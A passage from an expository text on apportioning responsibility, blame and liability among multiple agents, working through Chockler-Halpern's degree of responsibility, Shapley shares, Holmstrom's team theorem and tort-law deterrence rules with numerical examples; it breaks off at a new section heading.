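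The sum is 1 only when m = 1, meaning any single act was enough to cause the harm. It grows with m and reaches n when every act was necessary. The results for the three patterns of the 120-dollar case are as follows.

| Pattern | Degree of each | Charge on each | Total charge | Marginal contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 1/3 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| Any two suffice | 1/2 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
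| It takes all three | 1 | 120 | 360 | 120 |

Under the Shapley value, each agent pays 40 dollars in all three rows. The degree matches the marginal contribution when every act was necessary, and is still positive when none was. In an all-or-nothing case, a charge of degree times harm is at least the agent's marginal contribution, because an act that passes the but-for test has degree 1.

When agents' roles differ, the degree distinguishes a necessary act from a redundant one, unlike the Shapley value. In the salmon pond, the first firm's act was necessary and has degree 1. Each small firm has degree 1/2, since its act becomes decisive if the other small firm stays out. On the railway bridge, no load was necessary, but each becomes decisive if one other load is removed, so all three agents have degree 1/2. For a harm of 120 dollars, the charges are 120, 60 and 60 for the pond, and 60 each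 for the bridge. The Shapley value gives 80, 20 and 20 in both cases. On the bridge, however, the degree treats A, whose load was enough alone, the same as B and C.

Finding the smallest set of changes is easy in these examples. Chockler and Halpern prove that, in general, computing the degree belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a method that solves even NP-complete problems quickly in every case. If each variable has only two values, computing the degree is roughly as hard as an NP-complete problem.

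A low degree can also be desirable, as when the measure is used to check how well a system tolerates faults, which Chockler and Halpern suggest. If a component has degree 1 for the system's working, its failure would stop the system, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system survives the failure of any two components.

### A bottle worth 100 dollars

Chockler and Halpern test the measure in a legal setting by supposing that Ned owned the bottle and that it was worth 100 dollars. The sum of the children's degrees depends on how the bottle broke.

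| How the bottle broke | Suzy | Billy | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rocks hit together, and one was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 |
| Both rocks hit together, and it took two | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Suzy's rock hit first, all contingencies allowed | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Suzy's rock hit first, unreasonable contingencies excluded | 1/2 | 0 | 50 |

The last two rows differ over whether to allow a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses. If the model allows it, we can hold fixed that Billy threw and that his rock did not hit the bottle. Both are true, so neither counts as a change. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw alone, and her degree is 1. But the story makes Billy's aim perfect, so a modeller may rule this case out. The modeller then has to suppose that Billy never threw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

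So the sum can be below 1 as well as above it. In the last row, Ned would recover only half the price of his bottle, although it is clear who broke it. The Shapley value would still charge each child half in every row. Chockler and Halpern expect that standard legal practice would hold Billy partly responsible even when Suzy's rock arrived first. They also point to a principle of American tort law under which a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury, so a court that follows it would not use a degree of 1/2.

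### Naming the event and the variables

The degree applies to an event that either happened or didn't, such as the bottle shattering. The two firms' pollution did 1,600 dollars of harm and could have done more or less, so one has to choose an event such as "the harm was at least 1,000" before computing a degree. A emitted 15 units and B emitted 25, and the harm is the square of the total. The degrees below use zero emissions as the baseline.

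| Event | A | B | Total if each pays its degree times 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of at least 200 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1,600 |
| Harm of at least 500 | 1/2 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Harm of at least 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,200 |

Without A the harm would have been 625, and without B 225. Both figures are under 1,000, so each firm was decisive for that event. For "at least 500", B was still decisive but A was not. A becomes decisive if B cuts its emissions to 10 units, because the harm is then 625 with A and 100 without it. Making A decisive takes one change, so A has degree 1/2.

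This last step assumes that B could have emitted an amount between 0 and 25 units. If the model allows each firm to emit only its actual amount or nothing, A's degree for "at least 500" is 0. Shutting B down while A still emits leaves 225 dollars of harm, so the event no longer occurs and A does not qualify as a cause. Similarly, Halpern's voter with three votes, whose partner controls eight, has degree 1/2 if the two may split their votes and 0 if they may not.

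A's degree also depends on the baseline. If A's alternative was to emit the lawful 10 units, the harm without its negligence would have been 1,225, so A is no longer decisive for "at least 1,000". It becomes decisive if B emits 20 units, because the harm is then 1,225 when A emits 15 and 900 when A emits 10. A's degree therefore falls from 1 to 1/2.

Treating every dollar of harm as a separate event would avoid having to choose a threshold, although Chockler and Halpern don't propose this. If the baseline is zero emissions and output is adjustable, A was decisive for the top 975 dollars and has degree 1/2 for the other 625, so it would pay 1,287.50. B was decisive for 1,375 dollars and has degree 1/2 for the other 225, so it would pay 1,487.50. Each firm would pay its marginal contribution plus half of the remaining harm, and together they would pay 2,775 dollars.

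Grouping several people into one variable also changes the result. Chockler and Halpern model the unanimous election again with one variable for the first voter and another for the other ten. Changing the second variable is then enough to make the first voter decisive, so that voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. In the 120-dollar case, suppose that any one act suffices and that two of the three agents belong to one company. If the modeller counts the company as one agent, its charge drops from 80 dollars to 60 and the outsider's rises from 40 to 60. The Shapley value changes in the same way here, so a modeller who uses additive shares must still decide who counts as one agent.

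### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility uses the facts as they were. The degree of blame uses what the agent believed or should have believed. One lists the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, computes the degree of responsibility that the act would have in each, and takes the average weighted by the probabilities:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\times\text{degree of responsibility in }s$$

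Suppose Suzy thinks four situations equally likely before she throws. If Billy has already broken the bottle, her throw would have degree of responsibility 0. If his rock lands at the same time as hers, the degree is 1/2. If his rock lands after hers, or if he doesn't throw, the degree is 1. Her degree of blame is the average, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If one excludes the contingency in which Billy misses, the degree for the situation where his rock lands after hers falls to 1/2, which reduces her blame to 1/2.

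Chockler and Halpern use a firing squad to show how degree of responsibility differs from degree of blame. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

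Those degrees of blame sum to 1 because the marksmen share the same beliefs. If each man were certain that his own rifle was the live one, each would have degree of blame 1 relative to his own beliefs, and the sum would be 10; if each were certain that it was somebody else's, the sum would be 0. Anyone who sets a penalty this way therefore has to specify the beliefs as well as the event. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used three kinds: what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed, and what it believed afterwards. The dispute over the doctor who didn't know his drug was dangerous is about which of the first two to use.

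Uncertainty about the harm function affects blame in the same way. Suppose each agent in the 120-dollar case was sure that the others would act, and thought it equally likely that the harm required one act or all three. Each agent's degree of blame would be the average of 1/3 and 1, which is 2/3, so each would pay 80 dollars. Together they would pay 240 dollars, whether the harm actually required one act or three.

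Chockler and Halpern use a case from Glenn Shafer to illustrate blame for harm that is a matter of chance. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs 300 dollars, so the spraying costs the neighbour 30 dollars in expectation. Out of 100 such neighbours, 20 would catch a cold anyway and 10 would catch one only because of the spray. If the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that he would not have caught it without the spray is therefore 10 in 30. Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of 100 dollars. (The published text attributes Joe's responsibility to the wrong group, but its figure of 1/3 is correct.) If Joe pays 100 dollars for every cold, he expects to pay 30 dollars per neighbour, which equals the expected harm he adds.

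That result depends on assessing Joe's blame given that the cold occurred. Before the spraying, the chance that the spray would make the difference was 10 in 100. If Joe paid a tenth of 300 dollars each time a cold occurred, his expected payment would be 9 dollars, less than the expected harm of 30 dollars.

### Doubts about the measure

Chockler and Halpern wonder whether "degree of criticality" would have been a better name, since the number reflects only how close an act came to being decisive. A voter who elects somebody by 1 vote to 0 has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred voters who elect somebody by 100 to 99. The hundred voters might reasonably feel that their responsibility is more diffuse. Additive shares fit this intuition better, because a hundred equal voters dividing one victory get 1/100 each.

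Their other worry is about agents who contribute unequal amounts. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person degree 1/2 in both the preprint and the journal version. By their own definition each should have degree 1, since the porch would have held either load alone. The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load would then have been enough to collapse it, so each person has degree 1/2, and it does seem wrong to rate them equally.

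They remedy this by giving every variable a weight. An agent's degree becomes its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of the other variables that would have to change. On the 99-pound porch this gives 900/1,000 and 100/1,000. On the 999-pound porch nothing else has to change, so both people still have degree 1. Weights can therefore divide responsibility only among redundant acts.

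Ten years later Halpern called the 1/(k + 1) formula "naive" and listed alternatives. One alternative halves the degree with each further change, making it 1/2^k. Each of eleven unanimous voters would then have a degree of 1/32 instead of 1/6, and the sum would fall from 11/6 to 11/32. In the 120-dollar case, each agent would pay 30, 60 or 120 dollars, depending on the pattern. When any one act suffices, the payments would total 90 dollars, leaving the victim 30 dollars short.

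Another alternative counts how many different changes would make the act decisive. If the voter with three votes and his partner with eight can split their votes, the partner can change his vote in eight ways, by giving the other candidate anything from one vote to all eight. Only three of these, the splits of 5–3, 4–4 and 3–5, make the smaller voter decisive, so his degree would be 3/8. Under the original formula it is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if he had one vote and his partner a thousand. Halpern also gave a second formula that uses weights. If the weights are the numbers of votes, the smaller voter's degree is 3/11 under the earlier weighted formula and 1/9 under the second. But Halpern doubted that weights capture everything. If a third voter casts ten votes for the other candidate, the blocks of eight and three are both necessary to win, and many people would give both voters degree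 1 regardless of size. He left the choice open and noted that legal uses may have their own requirements. Psychologists, including Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), have used the degree as a starting point for models of how people judge responsibility.

A bigger revision, in Halpern's later definition, ranks situations by how normal they are and admits only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. Suppose a patient stays ill because his assigned doctor forgot to treat him. Any of the other 99 doctors in the hospital could have treated him too, so without the ranking, a model that includes them all makes each of them a cause. A doctor treating his own patient is more normal than a doctor forgetting to, so the assigned doctor's omission is still a cause under the ranking. The other 99 are no longer causes, because a doctor treating somebody else's patient is less normal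 than what actually happened.

The ranking can draw on law. Halpern's examples include safety standards for seat belts and the terms of a contract. A party that kept to the contract is then less likely to count as a cause. Halpern concedes that this flexibility also lets a modeller make any act stop being a cause, by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every contingency that would have shown the act's effect. Someone who uses this version to set penalties should therefore fix the norms before the harm occurs.

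### From a group's blame to each member's

None of these changes deals with an agent who could have done little alone but a good deal with others. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate the problem with 100 fishermen on a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would be pointless, and overfishes, and by the end of the year the fish are gone. The threshold formula gives each fisherman a degree of responsibility of 1/91, so the degrees sum to 100/91.

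Friedenberg and Halpern start from a different measure, called blameworthiness, which Halpern and a colleague had proposed for a single agent. It compares what the agent did with each alternative open to it. If the alternative would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome by δ and would have cost the agent an extra amount c (zero if it would have been cheaper), the score is

$$\delta\times\frac{N-c}{N}$$

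where N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost counts as an excuse. The agent's blameworthiness is its highest score over all alternatives. Unlike the degree of responsibility, it takes account of how much avoiding the harm would have cost. Each fisherman scores almost zero, because he thought that his restraint would change almost nothing, and he was right. Yet the fishermen together are plainly to blame.

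Friedenberg and Halpern therefore apply the formula to groups. Here δ is how much a group could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, for instance by paying for sensors that monitor each catch, and the cost includes the cost of coordinating. If the fishermen share no language and can't organise anything, the group's blameworthiness is close to zero as well. If they could have set up an effective system of fines at low cost, the group's blameworthiness is high. It depends on whether they could have set one up and at what cost, not on whether they wanted to. The formula gives a number for every group, as a harm function does, and the Shapley value then divides the number for the whole group among its members.

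In their example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven. Five members vote no and the bill fails, although everyone agrees that it should have passed. Member 1, one of the five, believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, which gave the bill a 54 per cent chance of passing without her vote. She also believed that if n members applied pressure, at a cost of 100 each, everybody's chance of voting yes would rise by 5n percentage points. If all seven did so, at a total cost of 700, each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.95, and the bill would almost certainly pass, an increase of 0.453 in its probability. The published results fit a value of 5,000 for N, so the cost factor is (5,000 − 700)/5,000, or 0.86, and the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × 0.86, or 0.390.

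Member 1's share of this is 0.073, and the other six divide the rest, at about 0.053 each. Hers is larger because she could also have changed her own vote, at an extra cost of 2,000. If that cost had been 500, her share would have been 0.120. If she had thought pressure would add only 3 points per person, the group's figure would have fallen to 0.317, but her own would have risen to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still scores 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others.

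These shares sum to the group's blameworthiness only when they all come from one set of beliefs and costs. With member 1's beliefs, the shares of all seven members sum to 0.390, so a regulator that charged each member her share times the harm would collect only 39 per cent of the loss. If each member is judged by her own beliefs and costs, the six scores that Friedenberg and Halpern report already sum to 0.487. Friedenberg and Halpern also mention the philosopher David Cooper, who would reject the division itself. He compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and can't be credited to individual ingredients.

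## Setting charges that deter each contributor

An agent deciding whether to take care compares the cost of care with the resulting drop in the charge it expects to pay. For society, care is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Both comparisons lead to the same decision if taking care lowers the agent's charge by as much as it lowers the harm. A careless agent should therefore pay its marginal contribution, which is the harm its carelessness adds given what the others actually do. The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility measure other things, so whether either deters carelessness depends on the harm function.

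### Three agents who can each take care for 50 dollars

Suppose each agent in the 120-dollar case can take care at a cost of 50 dollars. An agent that takes care adds nothing to the harm and is charged nothing. The table gives the charge on each agent when all three are careless, with the total in brackets.

| Pattern | Cheapest way to prevent the harm | Shapley share | Degree times harm | Marginal contribution |
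|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | All three take care, for 150 | 40 (120) | 40 (120) | 0 (0) |
| Any two suffice | Two take care, for 100 | 40 (120) | 60 (180) | 0 (0) |
| It takes all three | One takes care, for 50 | 40 (120) | 120 (360) | 120 (360) |

If any one act is enough to cause the harm, preventing it would cost 150 dollars and avoid 120 dollars of harm. The agents should therefore stay careless, and they do so under all three charges.

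If the harm occurs only when all three agents are careless, any one of them could prevent the 120-dollar loss by spending 50 dollars. Under Shapley shares, an agent would not spend 50 dollars to avoid a charge of 40. A charge of 120 dollars makes the spending worthwhile. Once one agent takes care, no harm occurs, and the other two pay nothing.

If carelessness by any two of the three agents is enough to cause the harm, two agents should take care. When all three are careless and each is charged its Shapley share of 40 dollars, no agent will start taking care alone, because care costs 50 dollars. If each is charged 60 dollars instead, one agent will take care to avoid the charge. The harm then requires both remaining agents to be careless, so each faces a charge of 120 dollars and one of them will take care too. The third can stay careless without causing harm. If two agents were already careful,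 Shapley shares would also keep them careful, because either one would pay 60 dollars if it stopped.

If carelessness by any m of n identical agents is enough to cause a harm H, at least n − m + 1 of them must take care to prevent it. That is worthwhile if care costs each of them less than H/(n − m + 1). Under the degree of responsibility, each agent pays exactly this amount when all n are careless, which is why the degree does well here. The Shapley share is H/n, which is lower unless m = 1.

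Charges based on the degree can still lead agents to spend too much on care. Suppose care costs each agent 70 dollars and any two of the three acts are enough to cause a loss of 120. Two careful agents spend 140 dollars to prevent that loss, yet neither will stop, because whichever one stopped would be charged 120. Another problem arises when agents have different costs. Suppose all three acts are needed to cause the loss, and care costs one agent 10 dollars and the others 70. One of the agents with the higher cost may be taking care, in which case the agent with the 10-dollar cost pays nothing and has no reason to take over.

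### What additive shares miss in the two-firm case

For the polluters, the harm is the square of total emissions. With A at 15 units and B at 25, harm rises at a rate of 80 per extra unit, whichever firm emits it. If the firms emit a and b units, A's Shapley share under strict liability is a² + ab, which rises at a rate of only 2a + b, or 55, per extra unit that A emits. The other 25 is added to B's share. When B emits more, its own share rises by 65 per unit and A's by 15. Each firm therefore saves less by cutting emissions than the harm it prevents.

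Charging firms their shares can also fail to deter a firm that should not operate at all. If A's activity is worth 800 to it, A will pay its share of 600 and continue, although its activity adds 975 to the harm. Charging the firms their marginal contributions of 975 and 1,375 corrects both errors, but the charges then total 2,350 for a harm of 1,600.

To see how much the firms would emit under each rule, suppose each earns 60a − a² from emitting a units, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The socially efficient amount is then 10 units each, which is the due-care limit in the example.

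| Charge under strict liability | Units emitted by each firm | Harm | Total charges | Profits minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3,600 | 0 | −1,800 |
| Shapley share | 12 | 576 | 576 | 576 |
| Marginal contribution | 10 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

Shapley shares achieve most of the possible improvement here, but they do less well with more firms. If many small firms pollute and harm is again the square of total emissions, a firm's last unit of emissions raises its share by only about half the harm that unit causes.

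### Holmstrom's theorem

A theorem about teams explains why charges that sum to the harm conflict with deterrence. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies people who share what they produce together and can each slack unnoticed. Its theorem says that if the members' pay depends only on the team's total output and always adds up to it, the efficient efforts can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own conduct. Border's (2004) notes on the article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, fill gaps in the original proof.

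The same argument works for charges that depend only on the total harm. Suppose n agents all take the efficient amount of care, and one of them relaxes just enough to raise the harm by a small amount ε. The agent saves about ε, because at the efficient point the last dollar spent on care prevents a dollar of harm. Deterring the agent requires raising its charge by about ε. But the court sees only the total harm and can't tell who relaxed, so it has to raise every agent's charge by about ε, or about nε in total. If the charges sum to the harm, they can rise by only ε in total, so with two or more agents they can't also deter each one.

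A shorter version of the proof uses calculus. Each agent's charge must rise at a rate of 1 with the harm, but if the charges sum to the harm, their rates must sum to 1, which is impossible with more than one agent. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only charges that vary smoothly with the harm, and a court might use a charge that jumps.

One solution is to let the total differ from the harm. Border gives a scheme in which each member gets a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus exceeds the member's cost of effort, and the bonuses total less than the output. The equivalent for the two firms is a fine of 401 on each whenever the harm exceeds 400. If B emits 10 units, A could gain at most 400 by emitting more, raising its profit from 500 to 900, so the fine is enough to deter A.

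A collective fine of this kind can also fail. If each firm expects the other to emit 30 units, neither can bring the harm down to 400 by itself, so both emit 30 and pay the fine. The harm is then 3,600. Raising the fine doesn't help, since each firm expects to pay no matter how much it emits.

For Holmstrom, one purpose of an outside owner is to break the budget by running incentive schemes whose payments don't add up to the output. He suggests that this gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that breaking the budget doesn't work in general if the agents are risk averse. He also found that a balanced contract can sometimes produce the efficient efforts with such agents. The balanced contract that works most widely is his "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the agents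 when the outcome is bad.

The theorem doesn't rule out every additive charge, because a court can often observe conduct as well as harm. Van Velthoven and van Wijck describe a rule that Kornhauser and Revesz proposed for strict liability. If nobody exceeds the efficient level, all the agents split the harm equally. If some do, they split it among themselves and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the efficient level is 10 units for each firm. If both comply, each pays 200. If A emits 11 units and B emits 10, A pays the whole harm of 441. The charges always sum to the harm, and with the profits assumed above, neither firm wants to exceed the efficient level. But the court has to know the efficient levels, and the rule can keep a firm operating when it should close. A firm that emits 10 units adds 300 to the harm but pays only 200, so it will keep operating even if its business is worth only 250.

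### Miceli and Segerson's rule

Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991 that each agent pay its marginal contribution to the harm, with inactivity as the baseline. Each agent then owes the whole harm, less a credit for the part that would have happened without it. The agent can't affect the credit, so it pays in full for any extra harm it causes. The credit keeps it from paying for harm it didn't add, which matters when it decides whether to be active at all.

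In their accident example, the expected loss is 60 with one actor active (0.08 × 750) and 150 with two (0.20 × 750), so the second actor adds 90. Suppose the activity is worth 80 to each actor. If they split the cost of an accident equally, each expects to pay 75, and both stay active for a combined gain of 160 − 150 = 10. Under Miceli and Segerson's rule, each would expect to pay 90, so one drops out. The other then expects to pay 60, and the combined gain is 20.

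Van Velthoven and van Wijck use the same principle to work out when shares should sum to one. Let p₀ be the probability of harm from natural causes, and let p_A and p_B be the amounts that A and B would each add alone. If both are careless, the probability is p₀ + p_A + p_B + α, where α is the extra risk from the combination. The right share for A is

$$\frac{p_A+\alpha}{p_0+p_A+p_B+\alpha}$$

and the formula for B has the same form. If the victim bears the share due to nature, the shares sum to

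$$1+\frac{\alpha}{p_0+p_A+p_B+\alpha}$$

The shares should sum to one only when α is zero, meaning that the risks add up. An agent's best choice then doesn't depend on what the others do or on who moves first, so shares that sum to the harm also deter correctly. The shares should sum to more than one if the acts reinforce each other (α is positive) and to less than one if they partly duplicate each other (α is negative).

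When the combined risk isn't the sum of the separate risks, Van Velthoven and van Wijck find that the rule always has an efficient equilibrium if the agents act independently and at the same time, though it may also have an inefficient one. The rule can also fail if the agents coordinate or act in sequence. The following cases apply their analysis to Miceli and Segerson's accident. The gain is the value of the activities that go ahead minus the expected accident loss.

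| How A and B act | Value to A | Value to B | Possible bad outcome | Gain | Best outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 85 | 65 | Only B is active | 5 | Only A is active | 25 |
| In concert | 100 | 95 | Only A is active | 40 | Both are active | 45 |
| A first, paying only for the risk it adds at the time | 70 | 100 | Both are active | 20 | Only B is active | 40 |
| A first, paying also for the extra risk once B joins | 65 | 85 | Only A is active | 5 | Only B is active | 25 |

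Agents acting in concert have a reason to avoid the excess charge. If both are active, they expect to pay 180 for an expected loss of 150, so they do better by keeping one out, even though social welfare is higher when both operate. Van Velthoven and van Wijck recommend joint liability for such groups. The group then pays for the actual harm, and its members can divide the payment among themselves.

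In the third case A expects to pay 60 and B 90, so the charges sum to the expected loss. This is the same method as charging the polluters 225 and 1,375 in the order in which they emitted. A ignores the extra risk that arises once B joins, so it carries on when it should stop. Young, Faure and Fenn concluded in 2007 that this method gives efficient incentives, but van Velthoven and van Wijck argue that this is wrong. Even if A has to pay for the extra risk, it can exploit moving first. In the last case, A's activity makes B's unprofitable, although B's is more valuable.

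### When no single act made a difference

A more basic weakness of marginal charges is that nobody pays when the acts were redundant, as with the two house fires. For a long time, economists did not see this as a problem for deterrence because of a result Shavell published in 1980. If each agent expects the others to take due care, it knows that its own carelessness would decide the outcome and that it would have to pay, so everyone taking care is an equilibrium.

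Lando and Schweizer showed that everyone being careless can be an equilibrium too. In their river example, one polluter alone kills 70 fish and two together kill 100. Each fish is worth 1, and avoiding pollution costs each firm 49. Both firms should take care, since together they would spend 98 to save 100 fish. But if both pollute, each is charged its marginal contribution of 30, and neither will spend 49 to avoid paying 30. The firms prefer this equilibrium because each pays 30 instead of 49. If care cost 31, both polluting would still be an equilibrium, and society would lose fish worth 100 to save 62 in the cost of care.

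Under negligence, Shapley shares remove the bad equilibrium. Each polluting firm pays 50, the average of 70 and 30, so each prefers to spend 49 on care. This follows from what Lando and Schweizer call the compensation principle, under which every equilibrium is efficient if an agent that takes due care pays nothing, whatever the others do, and the careless agents together always pay at least the harm that their negligence added.

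The proof takes a few lines. In an equilibrium, let agent i spend c_i on care and pay d_i in damages, and let h be the harm. Let c_i* be the cost of due care for agent i, and h* the harm if everyone takes due care. Agent i could always take due care and pay no damages, so in equilibrium it can't be bearing more than c_i*:

$$c_i+d_i\le c_i^*$$

Now add this up over all the agents. The damages sum to at least h − h*, so

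$$\sum_i c_i+h\le\sum_i c_i^*+h^*$$

The right-hand side is the smallest possible sum of care costs and harm, because the court sets due care to minimize that sum, so the equilibrium must be efficient. The principle holds for any number of agents acting at the same time. Lando and Schweizer also prove a converse. If damages are less than the added harm in some situation where every agent has departed from due care, then that situation is an inefficient equilibrium for some costs of care.

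This result is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem because, under negligence, an agent's payment depends on its own conduct as well as on the total harm. Careful agents pay nothing for any remaining harm.

The proof does not require the damages to be Shapley shares. Lando and Schweizer note that dividing the loss in proportion to the amounts of pollutant would also work, as would joint liability. Richard Wright's necessary-element test would work too. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value because it can give degrees and satisfies its fairness axioms. When the harm function is supermodular, charging marginal contributions also deters, since they sum to at least the added harm, as the two firms' contributions above due care do.

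The court does have to set due care at the efficient level for the group. If carelessness by any two of three agents causes the harm of 120, and care costs each agent 50, the efficient standard requires care from only two of them. The third agent's carelessness is then lawful, and either of the others would cause the harm by also being careless. If both are careless, each has a Shapley share of 60, which exceeds the cost of care and so deters them. If the court required care from all three, they would have to spend 150 to prevent a loss of 120. Their shares would fall to 40 each, and all three staying careless would be stable again. When the agents are identical, the court can't use the harm function to decide which one to exempt.

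Courts have treated redundant causes inconsistently. In *Sanders v. American Body Armor*, a man died of two bullet wounds, either of which would have killed him. The maker of his defective vest lost on appeal, although the vest could not have stopped one of the two bullets. In *Saunders System Birmingham v. Adams*, a company leased out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to use them. The court did not treat the company as a cause. Lando and Schweizer recommend holding an injurer liable for duplicated harm whenever the other sufficient cause was also negligent.

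It is uncertain how often injurers end up in the bad equilibrium. Lando and Schweizer cite laboratory games by Van Huyck and colleagues (1990) with a similar structure, in which most players at first chose the equivalent of the careless act and moved towards the efficient outcome only over repeated rounds. If accidents are rare and independent, the bad equilibrium may disappear, because two careless acts will seldom do the same damage at the same time. The result therefore fits pollution and breach of contract better than most traffic accidents. It also leaves out whether an agent should be active at all, and doesn't settle what happens when agents act in turn and the care required of later agents depends on what earlier ones did.

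### When better conduct raises an agent's share

A penalty that rises with partial improvement can discourage agents that improve step by step instead of going straight to due care. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, call a method of dividing blame performance-monotonic if an agent's blame never rises when it switches to behaviour that gives an equal or better joint result while the others behave as before. They study teams of agents that make a series of decisions, and divide blame for the gap between what the team achieved and the best it could have achieved.

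No method can be performance-monotonic and also satisfy three axioms of the Shapley value: summing to the whole, symmetry and the null-player axiom. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0. It earns 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. Any other combination earns 0.9.

Suppose both choose 0. The gap is 2, and either agent could have closed it alone by choosing 2. By symmetry, each gets blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead. The team earns 0.9, so the gap shrinks to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because the team earns 0.9 whatever agent 2 chooses, as long as agent 1 chooses 1. Agent 2 therefore gets no blame and agent 1 gets all of it, so agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's result.

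Marginal contributions avoid this problem because they don't have to sum to the gap. Agent 1's marginal contribution falls from 2 to 1.1, exactly as much as the result improves. But when both agents chose 0, their contributions summed to 4 for a gap of 2. A method that isn't performance-monotonic may still deter agents who can close the gap entirely. If agent 1 chose 2, there would be no gap, so it would get no blame.

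Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every possible group, one calculates how much of the gap the group could have closed if the other agents had carried on as before. That amount is split equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the sum of its parts divided by the number of groups:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{k_S}$$

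Here Δ_S is the amount that group S could have closed, and k_S is the number of its members who make a difference to some group. An agent who makes no difference to any group gets zero. In the two-agent example, when agent 1 improves, its blame falls from 1 to about 0.73. The method guarantees such a fall only if the improvement doesn't change which agents can make a difference.

The total charged under average participation never exceeds the harm, but it can be much lower. In the 120-dollar case, each agent is charged about 6 dollars if any one act suffices (about 17 in total), 23 if any two do (69 in total) and 40 if it takes all three (120 in total). When any two suffice and care costs 50 dollars, a charge of 23 deters even less than the Shapley share does.

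Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two small simulations. In one, two agents steered the same figure across a grid with dangerous squares. The second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so, and it planned its interventions using a model of how the first would behave. Its blame should be lowest when that model is accurate. Marginal contributions and average participation met this condition, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the second agent could get less blame by planning with a wrong model.

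The other simulation had four agents who all made the wrong choice, and varied how many would have had to change to put things right. When one was enough, marginal contributions summed to more than the loss. When two had to change, marginal contributions were all zero, and Banzhaf scores summed to more than the loss. Shapley shares always summed to the loss, and the total under average participation shrank as more agents had to change. These results confirm how the formulas behave, but they don't show that penalties change conduct, because no agent in the simulations responded to its blame.

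Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered judges who have to estimate how the agents behave. One cautious approach is to give each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence. In the simulations, this reduced charges based on marginal contribution to zero even when the possible errors in the estimates were small. This approach protects agents from excessive blame, but Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that it encourages bad behaviour by making penalties too low.

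### Agents who may not have to pay

Penalties may also need to exceed the harm because some agents are never caught. Shavell's rule of dividing the harm by the probability of paying applies even to a single injurer. With several agents, one first works out what each should expect to pay and then divides by that agent's own probability of having to pay:

$$\text{charge when caught}=\frac{\text{marginal contribution}}{\text{probability of paying}}$$

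Suppose the regulator catches firm A half the time and firm B four times in five. A should then pay 975/0.5 = 1,950 when caught, and B should pay 1,375/0.8, or about 1,719. The corrections for marginal contribution and for detection multiply. Charging A its marginal contribution of 975 instead of its Shapley share of 600 raises its charge by a factor of 1.625, and dividing by its chance of being caught doubles that, for a combined factor of 3.25.

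The corrections have different effects on the total collected over many cases. If the two firms' harms simply added up, dividing each charge by the probability of paying would make the total exceed the harm when both firms were caught, but the average total would equal the harm because the firms sometimes escape. The excess that comes from the harm function remains in the average, so the two firms' expected payments total 2,350 for a harm of 1,600, however likely the regulator is to catch them.

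Negligence charges must also be divided by the probability that a careless agent will have to pay them. In the case where any two of three agents suffice and the efficient standard requires care from two, each of those two can either spend 50 on care or risk a charge of 60. If the chance of having to pay is one half, the expected charge is 30, so both stay careless. Raising the charge to 120 brings the expected payment back to 60, which is more than care costs.

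The regulator should also check whether the agents it catches already pay for those who escape. Suppose each firm escapes half the time, independently of the other, and A owes the full 1,600 when only it is caught and its Shapley share of 600 when both are. A's expected payment is 550, a quarter of 1,600 plus a quarter of 600, which is too little to deter it from adding 975. But doubling the charges to allow for the chance of escape would raise the expected payment to 1,100, which is too much.

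## Checking for overcharging

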